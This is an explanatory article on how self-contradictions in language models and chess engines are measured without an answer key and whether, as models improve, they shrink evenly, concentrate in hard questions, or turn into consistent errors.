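# How the remaining contradictions in more capable AI models are distributed

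## What contradictions in AI answers are and how they are measured

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contradicts itself when it gives answers that cannot all be correct, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. Its choices are also contradictory when no single ranking can produce them, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. More capable models contradict themselves less often than weaker ones. The contradictions that remain in a more capable model are its residual incoherence.

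Researchers have evidence for different accounts of where the remaining contradictions occur. Contradictions may have decreased by about the same proportion on every kind of question. They may have disappeared from easy questions and remained on hard ones. Or a model may now give the same wrong answer every time to many questions on which it used to contradict itself. Which account is right matters most to people who have to find a model's errors without knowing the right answers.

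### Finding errors without an answer key

Testers normally mark a model's answers against the ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the model. For some questions, testers have no ground truth. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, studied three such cases. In chess, the best programs play better than any human who might correct them. In forecasting, the outcome lies in the future. In bail decisions, people disagree about what the right decision is, and when a suspect stays in jail, nobody learns whether they would have reoffended if released.

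Contradictions can reveal errors even when nobody can check the individual answers. Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup a model put Argentina's chance of winning the tournament at 50% and its chance of surviving the group stage at 40%. Nobody could have checked either forecast at the time. But a team cannot win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so winning cannot be the more likely of the two, and at least one forecast is wrong. The contradiction does not show whether the model overestimated Argentina's chance of winning, underestimated its chance of surviving the group stage, or both.

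Fluri and colleagues gave this reasoning a general form. A consistency check is a test that asks related questions and looks for answers that break a known logical relation. It needs a relation P among the inputs, which a person can verify, and a relation Q that must hold among the true answers whenever P holds among the inputs. A model $f$ is consistent with respect to P and Q if, for all inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$,

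$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

In the football example, P is the fact that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is the requirement that the first probability be no larger than the second. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them must be wrong, because the true answers satisfy Q. Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, to check programs whose correct output they cannot easily work out.

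*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces ten checks for forecasts. The table shows four of them and a monotonicity check from Fluri and colleagues.

| Check | Relation among the questions (P) | Relation among the answers (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | One question asks about an event, the other about its not happening | The two probabilities add up to 1 |
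| Paraphrase | Both questions ask the same thing in different words | The two probabilities are equal |
| Consequence | The first event guarantees the second | The first probability is no larger than the second |
| Conditional | The questions concern A, B given A, and both together | The first two probabilities multiply to the third |
| Monotonicity | The questions ask for the men's 100-metre record by successive years | The predicted time never rises |

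Answers that fail a check must include an error, but answers can pass and still be wrong. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and consequence checks, even though its answers contain no information about the world.

When answers are numbers, researchers also have to decide how large a contradiction must be before it counts. Fluri and colleagues called a violation strong if it was above 0.2, which for an event and its opposite means two probabilities that add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. Paleka and colleagues instead measured a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. If a model gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election, a trader who bets against both forecasts profits whichever party wins. Their formula gives this pair of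 forecasts a score of about 0.04. They count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for two probabilities that total 110%. The formula also gives higher scores to contradictions near certainty. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 for an event and its opposite score more than five times as much as 0.5 and 0.6, although both totals are 0.1 away from 1.

Paleka and colleagues included the tolerance because forecasts vary slightly between runs, and a model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next is not badly flawed. But the violation rate, the share of checks that a model fails, then depends on where the researchers set the threshold, so two studies with different thresholds can report very different rates for the same behaviour.

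### Repeating a question and asking a related one

The variation between 48% and 50% has a different cause from the contradiction about Argentina. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may give different answers when asked the same question several times. This is called resampling disagreement. It is the simplest kind of contradiction, because two different answers cannot both be correct when a question has one right answer. It is also the easiest to measure, and many experiments measure nothing else. Their results do not apply to contradictions between answers to different questions.

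Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo each forecasting question in four different wordings and found strong violations of consistency in about 30% of the tests. As a control, they asked each question four times word for word, and strong violations fell to 6%. Randomness alone could therefore account for about a fifth of the inconsistency, and the rest appeared only when the wording changed. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input can still contradict itself. When they ran the chess engine Leela Chess Zero in a deterministic setup, it evaluated some positions very differently after the board was rotated.

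More recent models show a similar gap on logic problems. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) introduces 390 case files, each with a set of premises about something like a schedule or access rights, and several questions that depend on one another. The model has to say whether each statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or is left undetermined. A logic solver then checks whether all the answers could be true together. When the researchers sampled each question 20 times and took the majority answer, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, answered 86% of the questions correctly, but its answers were consistent in only 63% of the question sets. Across five models, majority voting gave consistent answers in 53% to 63% of the sets, compared with 50% to 60% for a single reasoned answer per question. Majority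 voting reduces chance variation in the answer to each question, but it doesn't check the answers to different questions against each other.

Those percentages reflect more than contradictions between answers. The solver checks the answers together with the premises, so one answer that conflicts with the case file makes the whole set inconsistent, even if no two answers conflict with each other. The measure also misses every wrong answer of "undetermined", because that answer gives the solver no claim to check.

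Resampling can also produce false alarms. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question has two reasonable readings, or because the test forces it to choose when it has no preference. They cite an experiment on choices between people of different nations in which GPT-4o took a neutral option in every comparison once the researchers had added one. Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear-cut answers, asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 times, and had another language model sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. The models averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. That is very little self-contradiction, but the test only compared answers to the same question, on topics where Graham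 and colleagues thought contradictions would be hard to excuse.

### Errors that recur and errors that do not

With a question that has a known answer, repeated sampling can also separate two kinds of error. Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs on every attempt: a model that answers B every time, when the answer is A, shows pure bias. Variance is the part that changes from attempt to attempt: a model that usually answers A, but now and then slips to B, C or D, shows almost pure variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments and split the error as

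$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model repeats the same errors every time, to 1, when all its errors are random.

Error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, regardless of how many there are, and is easily misread as a rate of self-contradiction. Graham and colleagues worked out that on multiple-choice questions it is approximately the share of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that are wrong. If a model answers correctly on eight of nine attempts, one sample differs from its most common answer and that same sample is wrong, so its error-incoherence is 1.000, the maximum. If a model gives the same wrong answer on eight of nine attempts and the right answer on the ninth, one sample differs and eight are wrong, so it scores 0.125.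 Both models contradict themselves equally often. Error-incoherence can therefore rise even when contradictions become less frequent.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, defined a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, on every sample, like naming Sydney as the capital of Australia each time in slightly different words. In their test, 15 random samples must all match the answer that the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word. The test becomes stricter as the number of samples grows. A wrong answer that appears on 90% of samples would appear on all 15 about one time in five, but on all of five samples about three times in five. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, instead measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem are the same.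 In Qwen3, a family of Chinese models whose reasoning the user can switch on and off, that probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons.

Repeating a question cannot expose a self-consistent error, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this as a weakness of using agreement between samples as a sign of confidence. Asking a related question sometimes exposes the error. For example, a model might accept on every sample that 61 is larger than 72. If it also accepts on every sample that 61 is smaller than 72, the two answers contradict each other, which shows that one is wrong.

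### Complement pairs and flips

A complement pair is two claims of which exactly one is true. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses such pairs to study errors that two models share, and the numbers 61 and 72 come from its example. A model judges each claim separately, so there are four possible results.

| True claim: 61 is smaller than 72 | False claim: 61 is larger than 72 | Result | Does a contradiction show? |
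|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Rejects | Correct | No |
| Accepts | Accepts | Contradiction | Yes |
| Rejects | Rejects | Contradiction | Yes |
| Rejects | Accepts | Flip | No |

In a flip, a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so it is wrong but does not contradict itself. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the answers alone cannot distinguish a flip from a correct verdict. If the labels that say which claim is true were swapped, a correct verdict would become a flip, although the model's answers would be the same. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradictions show without any labels that the models made an error. The other 4 are flips, and the models' answers look the same as they would if both models were correct.

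The proof applies to each pair separately. A tester who also asks whether 61 is smaller than 70, and whether 70 is smaller than 72, may still catch a flip on 61 and 72, because the three answers would contradict each other. This works only if the model answers the extra questions correctly, since errors that are consistent with the flip would leave no contradiction to find.

### The three patterns in 1,000 pairs

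An invented example makes the competing accounts precise. Testers give an older model 1,000 complement pairs, 800 easy and 200 hard. It contradicts itself on 90 easy pairs and 60 hard ones, and flips another 50, so it errs on 200 pairs. Three stronger models each err on only 40. In Model E (for "even"), every kind of error has shrunk by the same proportion. In Model H (for "hard"), most of the remaining contradictions are on hard pairs. In Model F (for "flips"), most of the remaining errors are flips, which don't involve a contradiction.

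| Model | Contradictions on easy pairs | Contradictions on hard pairs | All contradictions | Flips | Pairs wrong | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90 | 60 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 15% |
| Model E | 18 | 12 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3% |
| Model H | 3 | 27 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3% |
| Model F | any split | any split | 5 | 35 | 40 | 0.5% |

Model E has a fifth as many contradictions as the older model on both easy and hard pairs, and a fifth as many flips. The older model contradicted itself on 11.25% of easy pairs and 30% of hard pairs, while Model E does so on 2.25% and 6%. In both models, a hard pair is 2.7 times as likely to produce a contradiction as an easy one. "Uniform" shrinkage thus means that both rates fall by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. A researcher who tests only Model E and finds more contradictions on hard questions would still need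 to compare it with the older model to show that contradictions have become more concentrated there.

In Model H, by contrast, contradictions on easy pairs fell thirtyfold and those on hard pairs fell by only a little more than half. Hard pairs make up a fifth of the test but account for nine tenths of the contradictions. The overall violation rate is 3%, the same as Model E's, so a study that reports only the overall rate would not show the difference between the two models.

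Models E, F and H are each right on 96% of pairs, but Model F's violation rate is a sixth of the others', so a ranking by consistency would put it far ahead. A check that uses no answer key would expose 30 of the 40 errors in each of Models E and H, but only 5 of the 40 in Model F. Real models may well mix these patterns, with contradictions left in hard questions and flips everywhere else.

These differences are even harder to see in small tests. A sample of 100 easy pairs would contain no contradictions from Model H about two times in three, and none from Model E about one time in ten, so finding none is weak evidence for either pattern.

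### Three meanings of "hard"

In the example, the pairs are already sorted into easy and hard. Researchers sort them in different ways, and the same question can be hard in one sense and easy in another.

One sense in which a question can be hard is that it takes long reasoning to answer, like a graduate-level physics problem with several dependent steps. Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by the length of the reasoning a model produced before answering. In some experiments, they used the reasoning length of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to group questions for the whole Qwen3 family. Accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer, which supports using length as a proxy for complexity. However, the measure depends on the model, and a model can reason at length about a question that doesn't need it.

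A question can instead be hard because it requires rare knowledge, such as the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century official. If the model did not learn that fact in training, it cannot work it out by reasoning further. Tan and colleagues come closest to this sense of "hard" with their questions from SciQ and TriviaQA, collections of science and trivia questions, but they did not rank the questions by how rare the facts are.

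The questions in Fluri and colleagues' work are hard to grade because no ground truth is available. They are not necessarily difficult or slow for the model to answer. For example, a model may need only a few lines of extrapolation to forecast how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2040, but nobody can check the forecast before 2040. Conversely, a long multiplication may take a model many steps, but a pocket calculator can check the answer.

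Which meaning researchers choose also limits what they can measure. Measuring bias, error-incoherence, self-consistent errors or flips requires knowing the correct answer, so studies of them can use only questions with known answers, though these may involve long reasoning or rare facts. The correct answer to the Everest forecast is not yet known, so a tester can count only contradictions, such as a model's prediction for 2040 being lower than its prediction for 2035.

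## The view that contradictions shrink everywhere at a similar rate

The clearest evidence for uniform shrinkage, the pattern of the invented Model E, comes from chess. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Before Leela rates a position, it searches possible continuations, and the user sets how many positions, called nodes, it examines. More nodes make it stronger, so researchers can change its strength and leave everything else the same, which is rarely possible with language models.

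Leela rates a position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. Leaving draws aside, a difference of 0.5 between two ratings is a difference of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. Fluri and colleagues ran four checks, each comparing positions that should be worth the same. Three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. The fourth needs positions without pawns, which are rare in such games, so they generated 200,000 random boards with eight pieces each. The table gives the share of positions on which Leela's ratings differed by more than a given amount when it searched 400 nodes.

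| Check | What changes | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | The pawnless board is rotated or reflected | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Leela's own best move is played | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | The only legal move is played | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | White and Black swap positions | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

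Large contradictions are rare in random samples, although a targeted search finds more. A gap above 0.5 after a recommended move occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions. In one failure, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Its estimate fell to 0% after that move, which gave White a chance to checkmate.

The four rates differ widely. Gaps above 0.1 were 87 times as common after board transformations as after mirroring. These differences are consistent with uniform shrinkage, which requires only that the rates fall at a similar speed.

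### How much contradiction more search removes

Fluri and colleagues measured that fall on the recommended-move check, using between 1 and 3,200 nodes. Eight times as much search, from 400 nodes to 3,200, cut the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and about 6.6, depending on the size of the gap. When they plotted failures against nodes with both axes logarithmic, the points for each size of gap lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a graph means that every doubling of search cuts failures by about the same factor:

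$$\text{violation rate} \propto N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes and $\alpha$ is the steepness of the line. Gaps above 0.1 fell from 2.6% to 0.5%, a factor of 5.2, so $\alpha = \ln 5.2 / \ln 8 \approx 0.79$. Cutting the rate to a tenth then takes $10^{1/\alpha}$ times as much search.

| Size of gap | Rate at 400 nodes | Rate at 3,200 nodes | Exponent $\alpha$ | Extra search for a further tenfold cut |
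|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 19.5% | 6.5% | 0.53 | about 78 times |
| Over 0.1 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.79 | about 18 times |
| Over 0.25 | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.91 | about 12 times |

The figures in the last column are extrapolations. For gaps above 0.05, the exponent was only 0.35 between 100 and 400 nodes, so that line gets steeper as search grows. For gaps above 0.25, the published rates are rounded, so the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.1.

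The decline was not quite uniform even across gap sizes, with larger gaps declining faster. At 400 nodes, gaps above 0.05 were about 100 times as common as gaps above 0.25, and at 3,200 nodes they were about 200 times as common. The check itself may be part of the reason. Each move played resolves some uncertainty about the result, so even a good engine's rating should shift slightly after its best move, and more search would not remove that shift.

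A similar rate of decline across gap sizes is also weak evidence of a similar rate across kinds of position. Suppose that at 400 nodes, a tenth of the gaps above 0.1 occur in sharp positions, where one move can decide the game, and the rest occur in quiet ones. If eight times as much search cut the number of these gaps by a factor of 6 in quiet positions but only 2.3 in sharp ones, the total would fall by a factor of 5.2, matching the observed fall. The sharp positions' share would still grow from 10% to 22%.

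The straight lines do count against the more extreme possibility that some kind of position does not improve at all. Failures in those positions would eventually make up most of the total, and the line would flatten. There is no sign of flattening up to 3,200 nodes. The rate of gaps above 0.1 halved from 1.0% at 1,600 nodes to 0.5% at 3,200.

A chess player who read the paper objected in an online discussion that Leela might not be superhuman with so few nodes. In one of the published examples, the player's own copy of Leela found the winning move in both versions of the position after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. A co-author replied by citing an outside estimate that a 2021 version of Leela had a rating of roughly 3,000 with 100 nodes and 3,300 with 1,000, while no human has reached 2,900. The player then accepted that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with hundreds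 of nodes, though probably not with one. So the scaling results from 100 nodes upwards are for an engine that already plays better than the people who would check it.

### Other chess engines and language models that rate positions

A test of Stockfish, another superhuman engine, comes closer to measuring the decline separately for different kinds of position. Fluri and colleagues ran Stockfish with an older rating function, which relies on rules written by chess experts, and had it search either 81,000 or about 4.1 million nodes. They were testing whether search or a better rating function does more for consistency, but their figures also show how fast each check improved. These are the shares of positions with a gap above 0.25.

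| Check | 81,000 nodes | 4.1 million nodes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 4.4% | 1.6% | 2.8 times |
| Position mirroring | 4.5% | 1.4% | 3.2 times |
| Forced move | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.3 times |
| Board transformation | 12.4% | 1.2% | 10 times |

On the three checks that used positions from real games, contradictions fell by nearly the same factor, as the uniform view predicts. On the artificial pawnless boards, they fell about three times as much. Those boards had by far the most contradictions at 81,000 nodes, so the worst area improved the most. This compares only two settings, but it is some evidence against the idea that contradictions always persist longest on unusual inputs.

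*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two later studies of Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues tested more than 40,000 positions with a search only ten half-moves deep and found contradictions under every symmetry they tried. Martin and colleagues repeated the test with deeper searches and found the engine much more consistent. They reported that for each position there is a depth beyond which the contradictions disappear. If so, enough search would remove the contradictions in any position. But some positions may need far more depth than others, and the contradictions remaining at any given depth would then be concentrated in those.

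Hu and colleagues tested six language models on chess positions in late 2025. Across four kinds of change to the positions, including reflecting the board left to right and describing it in words, the models that agreed most closely with the chess engine Stockfish were also the most consistent. The rankings by agreement and by consistency differed only in the order of the top two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

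All six models usually gave a pawnless board a very different rating after it was rotated 180 degrees. No model's two ratings were within three pawns' worth of each other in more than 10.6% of the rotated pairs, and the model that reached 10.6%, Grok 4.1 Fast, was the least accurate of the six. GPT-5.1 passed 97.4% of the pairs in which only the description changed, but fewer than 3% of the rotated ones. The models often misread the rotated boards. In 1,324 answers they called a legal position illegal, in many cases because they misread one side as having two kings. The boards were also unusual, because Hu and colleagues made them by deleting the pawns from randomly played games. Still, the models that were better at chess were no better at this test, which is hard to reconcile with contradictions shrinking everywhere.

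### Cycles in language models' choices

Outside chess, the broadest evidence for the uniform view concerns preferences. A model that chooses between A and B, B and C, and C and A can answer in eight ways. Two of these are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of such triads. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Cycles were much rarer in more capable models, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triads were cyclic. Later researchers have disputed how coherent such preferences are.

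*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in 20 newer models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some choices were between questions to answer, mostly from Quora, and others were between work assignments from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations. The model then had to start on the task it chose. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability and its rate of cycles was −0.67.

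The order of the options explains some of this improvement, because many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order and counted each answer as given, so the same model would produce cycles as often as one that chose at random. Some real models came close to always picking the first option. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured it by odds of 257 to 1.

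When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened slightly, to −0.60 across 14 models. On the work tasks it shrank to −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. They consider the full results more representative because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That reasoning holds for counting contradictions, but the filtered results matter more for working out where contradictions shrink, because they suggest that much of the progress on work tasks may come from getting rid of one flaw, sensitivity to order.

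Both studies measured an average, which can fall even if the rate in one area stays the same. For example, a model would have a cycle rate of 1% if it produced cycles in 10% of the triads on one tenth of all topics and in none of the rest. Wang and colleagues also had models choose only between tasks from different categories, such as a request for relationship advice and a troubleshooting question. They didn't test choices between two requests for relationship advice, where a model's preference might be weaker and cycles more likely.

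### Rewording the same question

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report separate figures for different subjects in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four collections, discarded rewordings that changed the meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models with random sampling switched off. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording (such as right or wrong) differs from its most common result across all wordings. A switch from one wrong answer to another does not count, but on the two collections of factual questions, a switch between a wrong answer and no answer does.

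The 13 models included six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Averaged over the four collections, the mismatch rate fell from 18.0% in the smallest model to 9.7% in the largest. The rates for the individual collections look much less even.

| Questions | Mismatch, 0.6B | Mismatch, 1.7B | Mismatch, 32B | Not answered correctly, 0.6B | Not answered correctly, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
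| GSM8K (school maths) | 17.7% | 11.4% | 4.1% | 37.3% | 5.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 11.9% | 6.2% | 41.1% | 7.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21.9% | 23.1% | 13.7% | 79.6% | 34.8% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 9.1% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 100% | 95.8% |

Mismatches fell about fourfold on both kinds of maths, but only 1.6-fold on common misconceptions. If contradictions had shrunk uniformly, the rates for all three collections should have fallen by about the same factor. On obscure facts, mismatches rose and then partly fell, but many of them were not contradictions. The smallest model gave practically no correct answers under any wording, so its mismatches were switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Even in the largest model, about half or more of the mismatches on obscure facts were such switches.

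A defender of the uniform view can reply that Qwen3 improved by different amounts in different subjects. Every contradiction contains at least one error, so contradictions should disappear where errors do. The table fits this idea fairly well. On school maths, errors fell by a factor of 6.4 and mismatches by a factor of 4.3. On competition maths the factors were 5.5 and 3.8, and on misconceptions they were 2.3 and 1.6. In all three collections, the factor for mismatches was about 70% of the factor for errors. On obscure facts, the largest model still got almost everything wrong, so little drop in mismatches would be expected.

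The contradiction and error rates agree partly because a maths mismatch is by definition a switch between a right answer and a wrong one. The MATH-500 figure for the largest model is also based on only about nine problems, and the figures for misconceptions include questions that a model left unanswered. More importantly, the reply makes the uniform view much less useful. If contradictions fall only as fast as errors do in each subject, they will remain wherever a model is still weak, which is close to the view that they are concentrated in hard questions.

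### Logical relations that do not improve

Progress also differs between kinds of logical relation. When Fluri and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2023 as forecasters, GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5-turbo on simple checks. Its rate of strong violations was 10.9% instead of 52.6% for an event and its opposite, and 16% instead of 42% for quantities that can only rise or only fall over time. On Bayes' rule it barely improved. This check takes two events, such as a party winning the presidency and the same party winning the popular vote, and requires that

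$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A).$$

GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated the rule in 68.6% of the 51 sets of questions and GPT-4 in 58.8%, a difference of five sets. At a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but their results show that a large gain on one check doesn't always carry over to another.

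Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, found some relations that larger models satisfied less often than smaller ones. They studied models that had been trained to predict text but not yet to answer questions. For a sentence such as "A Golden Retriever is a …", they took the model's probabilities for "dog" and "mammal" as the next word and rescaled them to estimate whether the model treats each word as a valid ending. A model that accepts "dog" should also accept "mammal". The table gives the share of examples on which the smallest and largest model of each family satisfied a relation better than chance.

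| Model family | Implication (a dog is a mammal) | Transitivity (a chain of two such steps) | Negation (accept a claim or its opposite, not both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270M to 12B | 79.7% to 45.2% | 81.0% to 40.4% | 18.5% to 19.2% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 68.7% to 50.0% | 52.7% to 35.2% | 23.1% to 22.7% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 82.8% to 64.1% | 76.4% to 56.4% | 17.2% to 20.9% |

These results may not refute the uniform view, even though two relations deteriorated in all three families and a third hardly changed, because the implication score can be higher for a less accurate model. If a model gives "dog" the probability $p_1$ and "mammal" the probability $p_2$, the implication holds with probability $1 - p_1(1 - p_2)$, and the model passes if this is above 0.75. A model that gives both words 0.3 passes with 0.79. A model that gives "dog" 0.9 and "mammal" 0.6 fails with 0.64, although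 both its probabilities are closer to the truth for a golden retriever.

The scores may also reflect how people write. "Dog" is a more natural ending for the sentence than "mammal", so a model that predicts text well should give it a higher probability. In the Gemma-3 family, the smallest model gave the broader word the higher probability on average, and the largest gave it to the more specific one. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. The results also don't show that a larger model, asked directly, would answer that a golden retriever is a dog but not a mammal. They support the claim that consistency can change in different directions for different relations better than the claim that contradictions grow with model size.

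### What measurements by subject would have to show

To support the uniform view, researchers would have to sort questions into kinds before testing, give them to several models of one family, and plot each kind's violation rate against capability on logarithmic axes. The lines would have to be parallel, though they could lie at different heights. The test should also include more demanding relations such as Bayes' rule, because simple checks alone would miss the kind of contradiction that remained in GPT-4.

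The chess experiments could provide the first such test with little extra work, because Fluri and colleagues released the positions they analysed together with Leela's ratings. Someone could sort the positions into sharp and quiet ones, or by the number of pieces. At 3,200 nodes, about 2,000 positions still had a gap above 0.1, enough to compare ten kinds of position with some 200 failures each. Only about 120 had a gap above 0.25, so ten kinds would have about 12 failures each, and chance alone would move each count by nearly 30%.

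Testing this view on language models would take much larger tests than researchers have run so far. Measuring a violation rate of 1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 10,000 checks for each kind of question and each model. Some of those questions would also need known answers. If flips did not shrink along with contradictions, as they do in Model E, a parallel decline in contradictions could simply mean that the model had begun to make its errors consistently. The experiments on Leela's ratings and on models' preferences cannot rule this out, because neither has known correct answers.

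## The view that contradictions gather in hard questions

Some experiments suggest that as models improve, their answers to easy questions become almost free of contradictions while their answers to hard questions improve more slowly, as in the invented Model H. Model E also contradicts itself more often on hard questions, so supporting this view requires evidence that the contradiction rate falls more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

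Many results fit both views. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) reports an experiment in which four small models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families answered 7,500 competition maths problems 40 times each. In every model, the number of distinct answers rose with the problem's difficulty level. This clearly links difficulty to resampling disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the link gets stronger as models improve.

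### How variance changes with model size

*The Hot Mess of AI* comes closer to answering that question. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning switched on, on 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice collection covering 57 subjects. Each model answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten random sets of a few example questions at the start of the prompt. The variance they measured therefore combines disagreement between repeated answers to the same prompt with changes caused by the examples.

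They sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning was, and calculated error-incoherence from each group's total variance and total error. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group as the models grew. Variance fell steeply on the questions with the shortest reasoning. On those with the longest, it fell much more slowly, and more slowly than bias. Two other ways of calculating bias and variance gave similar results.

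The invented figures below follow the same pattern. Bias falls fourfold on both easy and hard questions, while variance falls eightfold on the easy ones and only twofold on the hard ones.

| Questions and model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, small model | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Easy, large model | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| Hard, small model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
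| Hard, large model | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The large model's answers vary less than the small model's on both easy and hard questions. But the variance on hard questions is 5 times that on easy ones in the small model, and 20 times in the large one. This growing ratio distinguishes Model H from Model E.

Error-incoherence depends on something else, namely whether variance or bias falls faster within a group. If bias² shrinks with model size $N$ as $N^{-\beta}$ and variance as $N^{-\nu}$, then

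$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{1}{1 + cN^{\nu-\beta}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. It rises with size whenever variance shrinks more slowly than bias.

In the real data, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues call the rise noisy and describe the overall effect of scale as inconsistent in their summary. Critics have also questioned what a rise in error-incoherence, which is a ratio, means. The slopes of variance don't depend on that ratio, so they are better evidence that contradictions are becoming concentrated in hard questions.

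The way the researchers grouped the questions may exaggerate the effect. A model may reason for longer when it is unsure, so questions that were unusually hard for the largest model would tend to end up in the group with the longest reasoning, making its variance there look high compared with that of the smaller models. Reasoning lengths correlated across model sizes, which limits this problem, but grouping the questions by an unrelated model's reasoning lengths would avoid it.

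### Other questions and other models

The researchers repeated the analysis on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Again, as models grew, bias fell at similar rates in all groups of questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest group, where error-incoherence rose. They also tested the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. On the hardest GPQA questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with model size in both families. On the hardest MMLU questions, it rose in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.

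Model size mattered much less than the length of the reasoning. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, three leading reasoning models of mid-2025, also had higher error-incoherence on questions they reasoned about for longer. This held even though these three could express doubt without switching answers, by giving a probability for each option. Hägele and colleagues consider the link with long reasoning their most robust finding.

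In these experiments, a "hard" question is one that models reason about for a long time, whether or not people find it hard. Human experts labeled the GPQA questions by difficulty, and the models reasoned for about equally long on questions in the three hardest categories. Models from different companies tended to reason longest on the same questions, so reasoning length measures something the models share. A tester could find those questions by running another model, but not from the experts' labels.

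### Long attempts at the same question

A question's difficulty does not fully explain the link with length either. For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues split a model's answers into those that used more reasoning than usual for that question and those that used less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, when they split attempts by how many actions the model took. Every question appears in both halves, so harder questions cannot be the cause. Contradictions seem to gather in long attempts as well as in hard questions.

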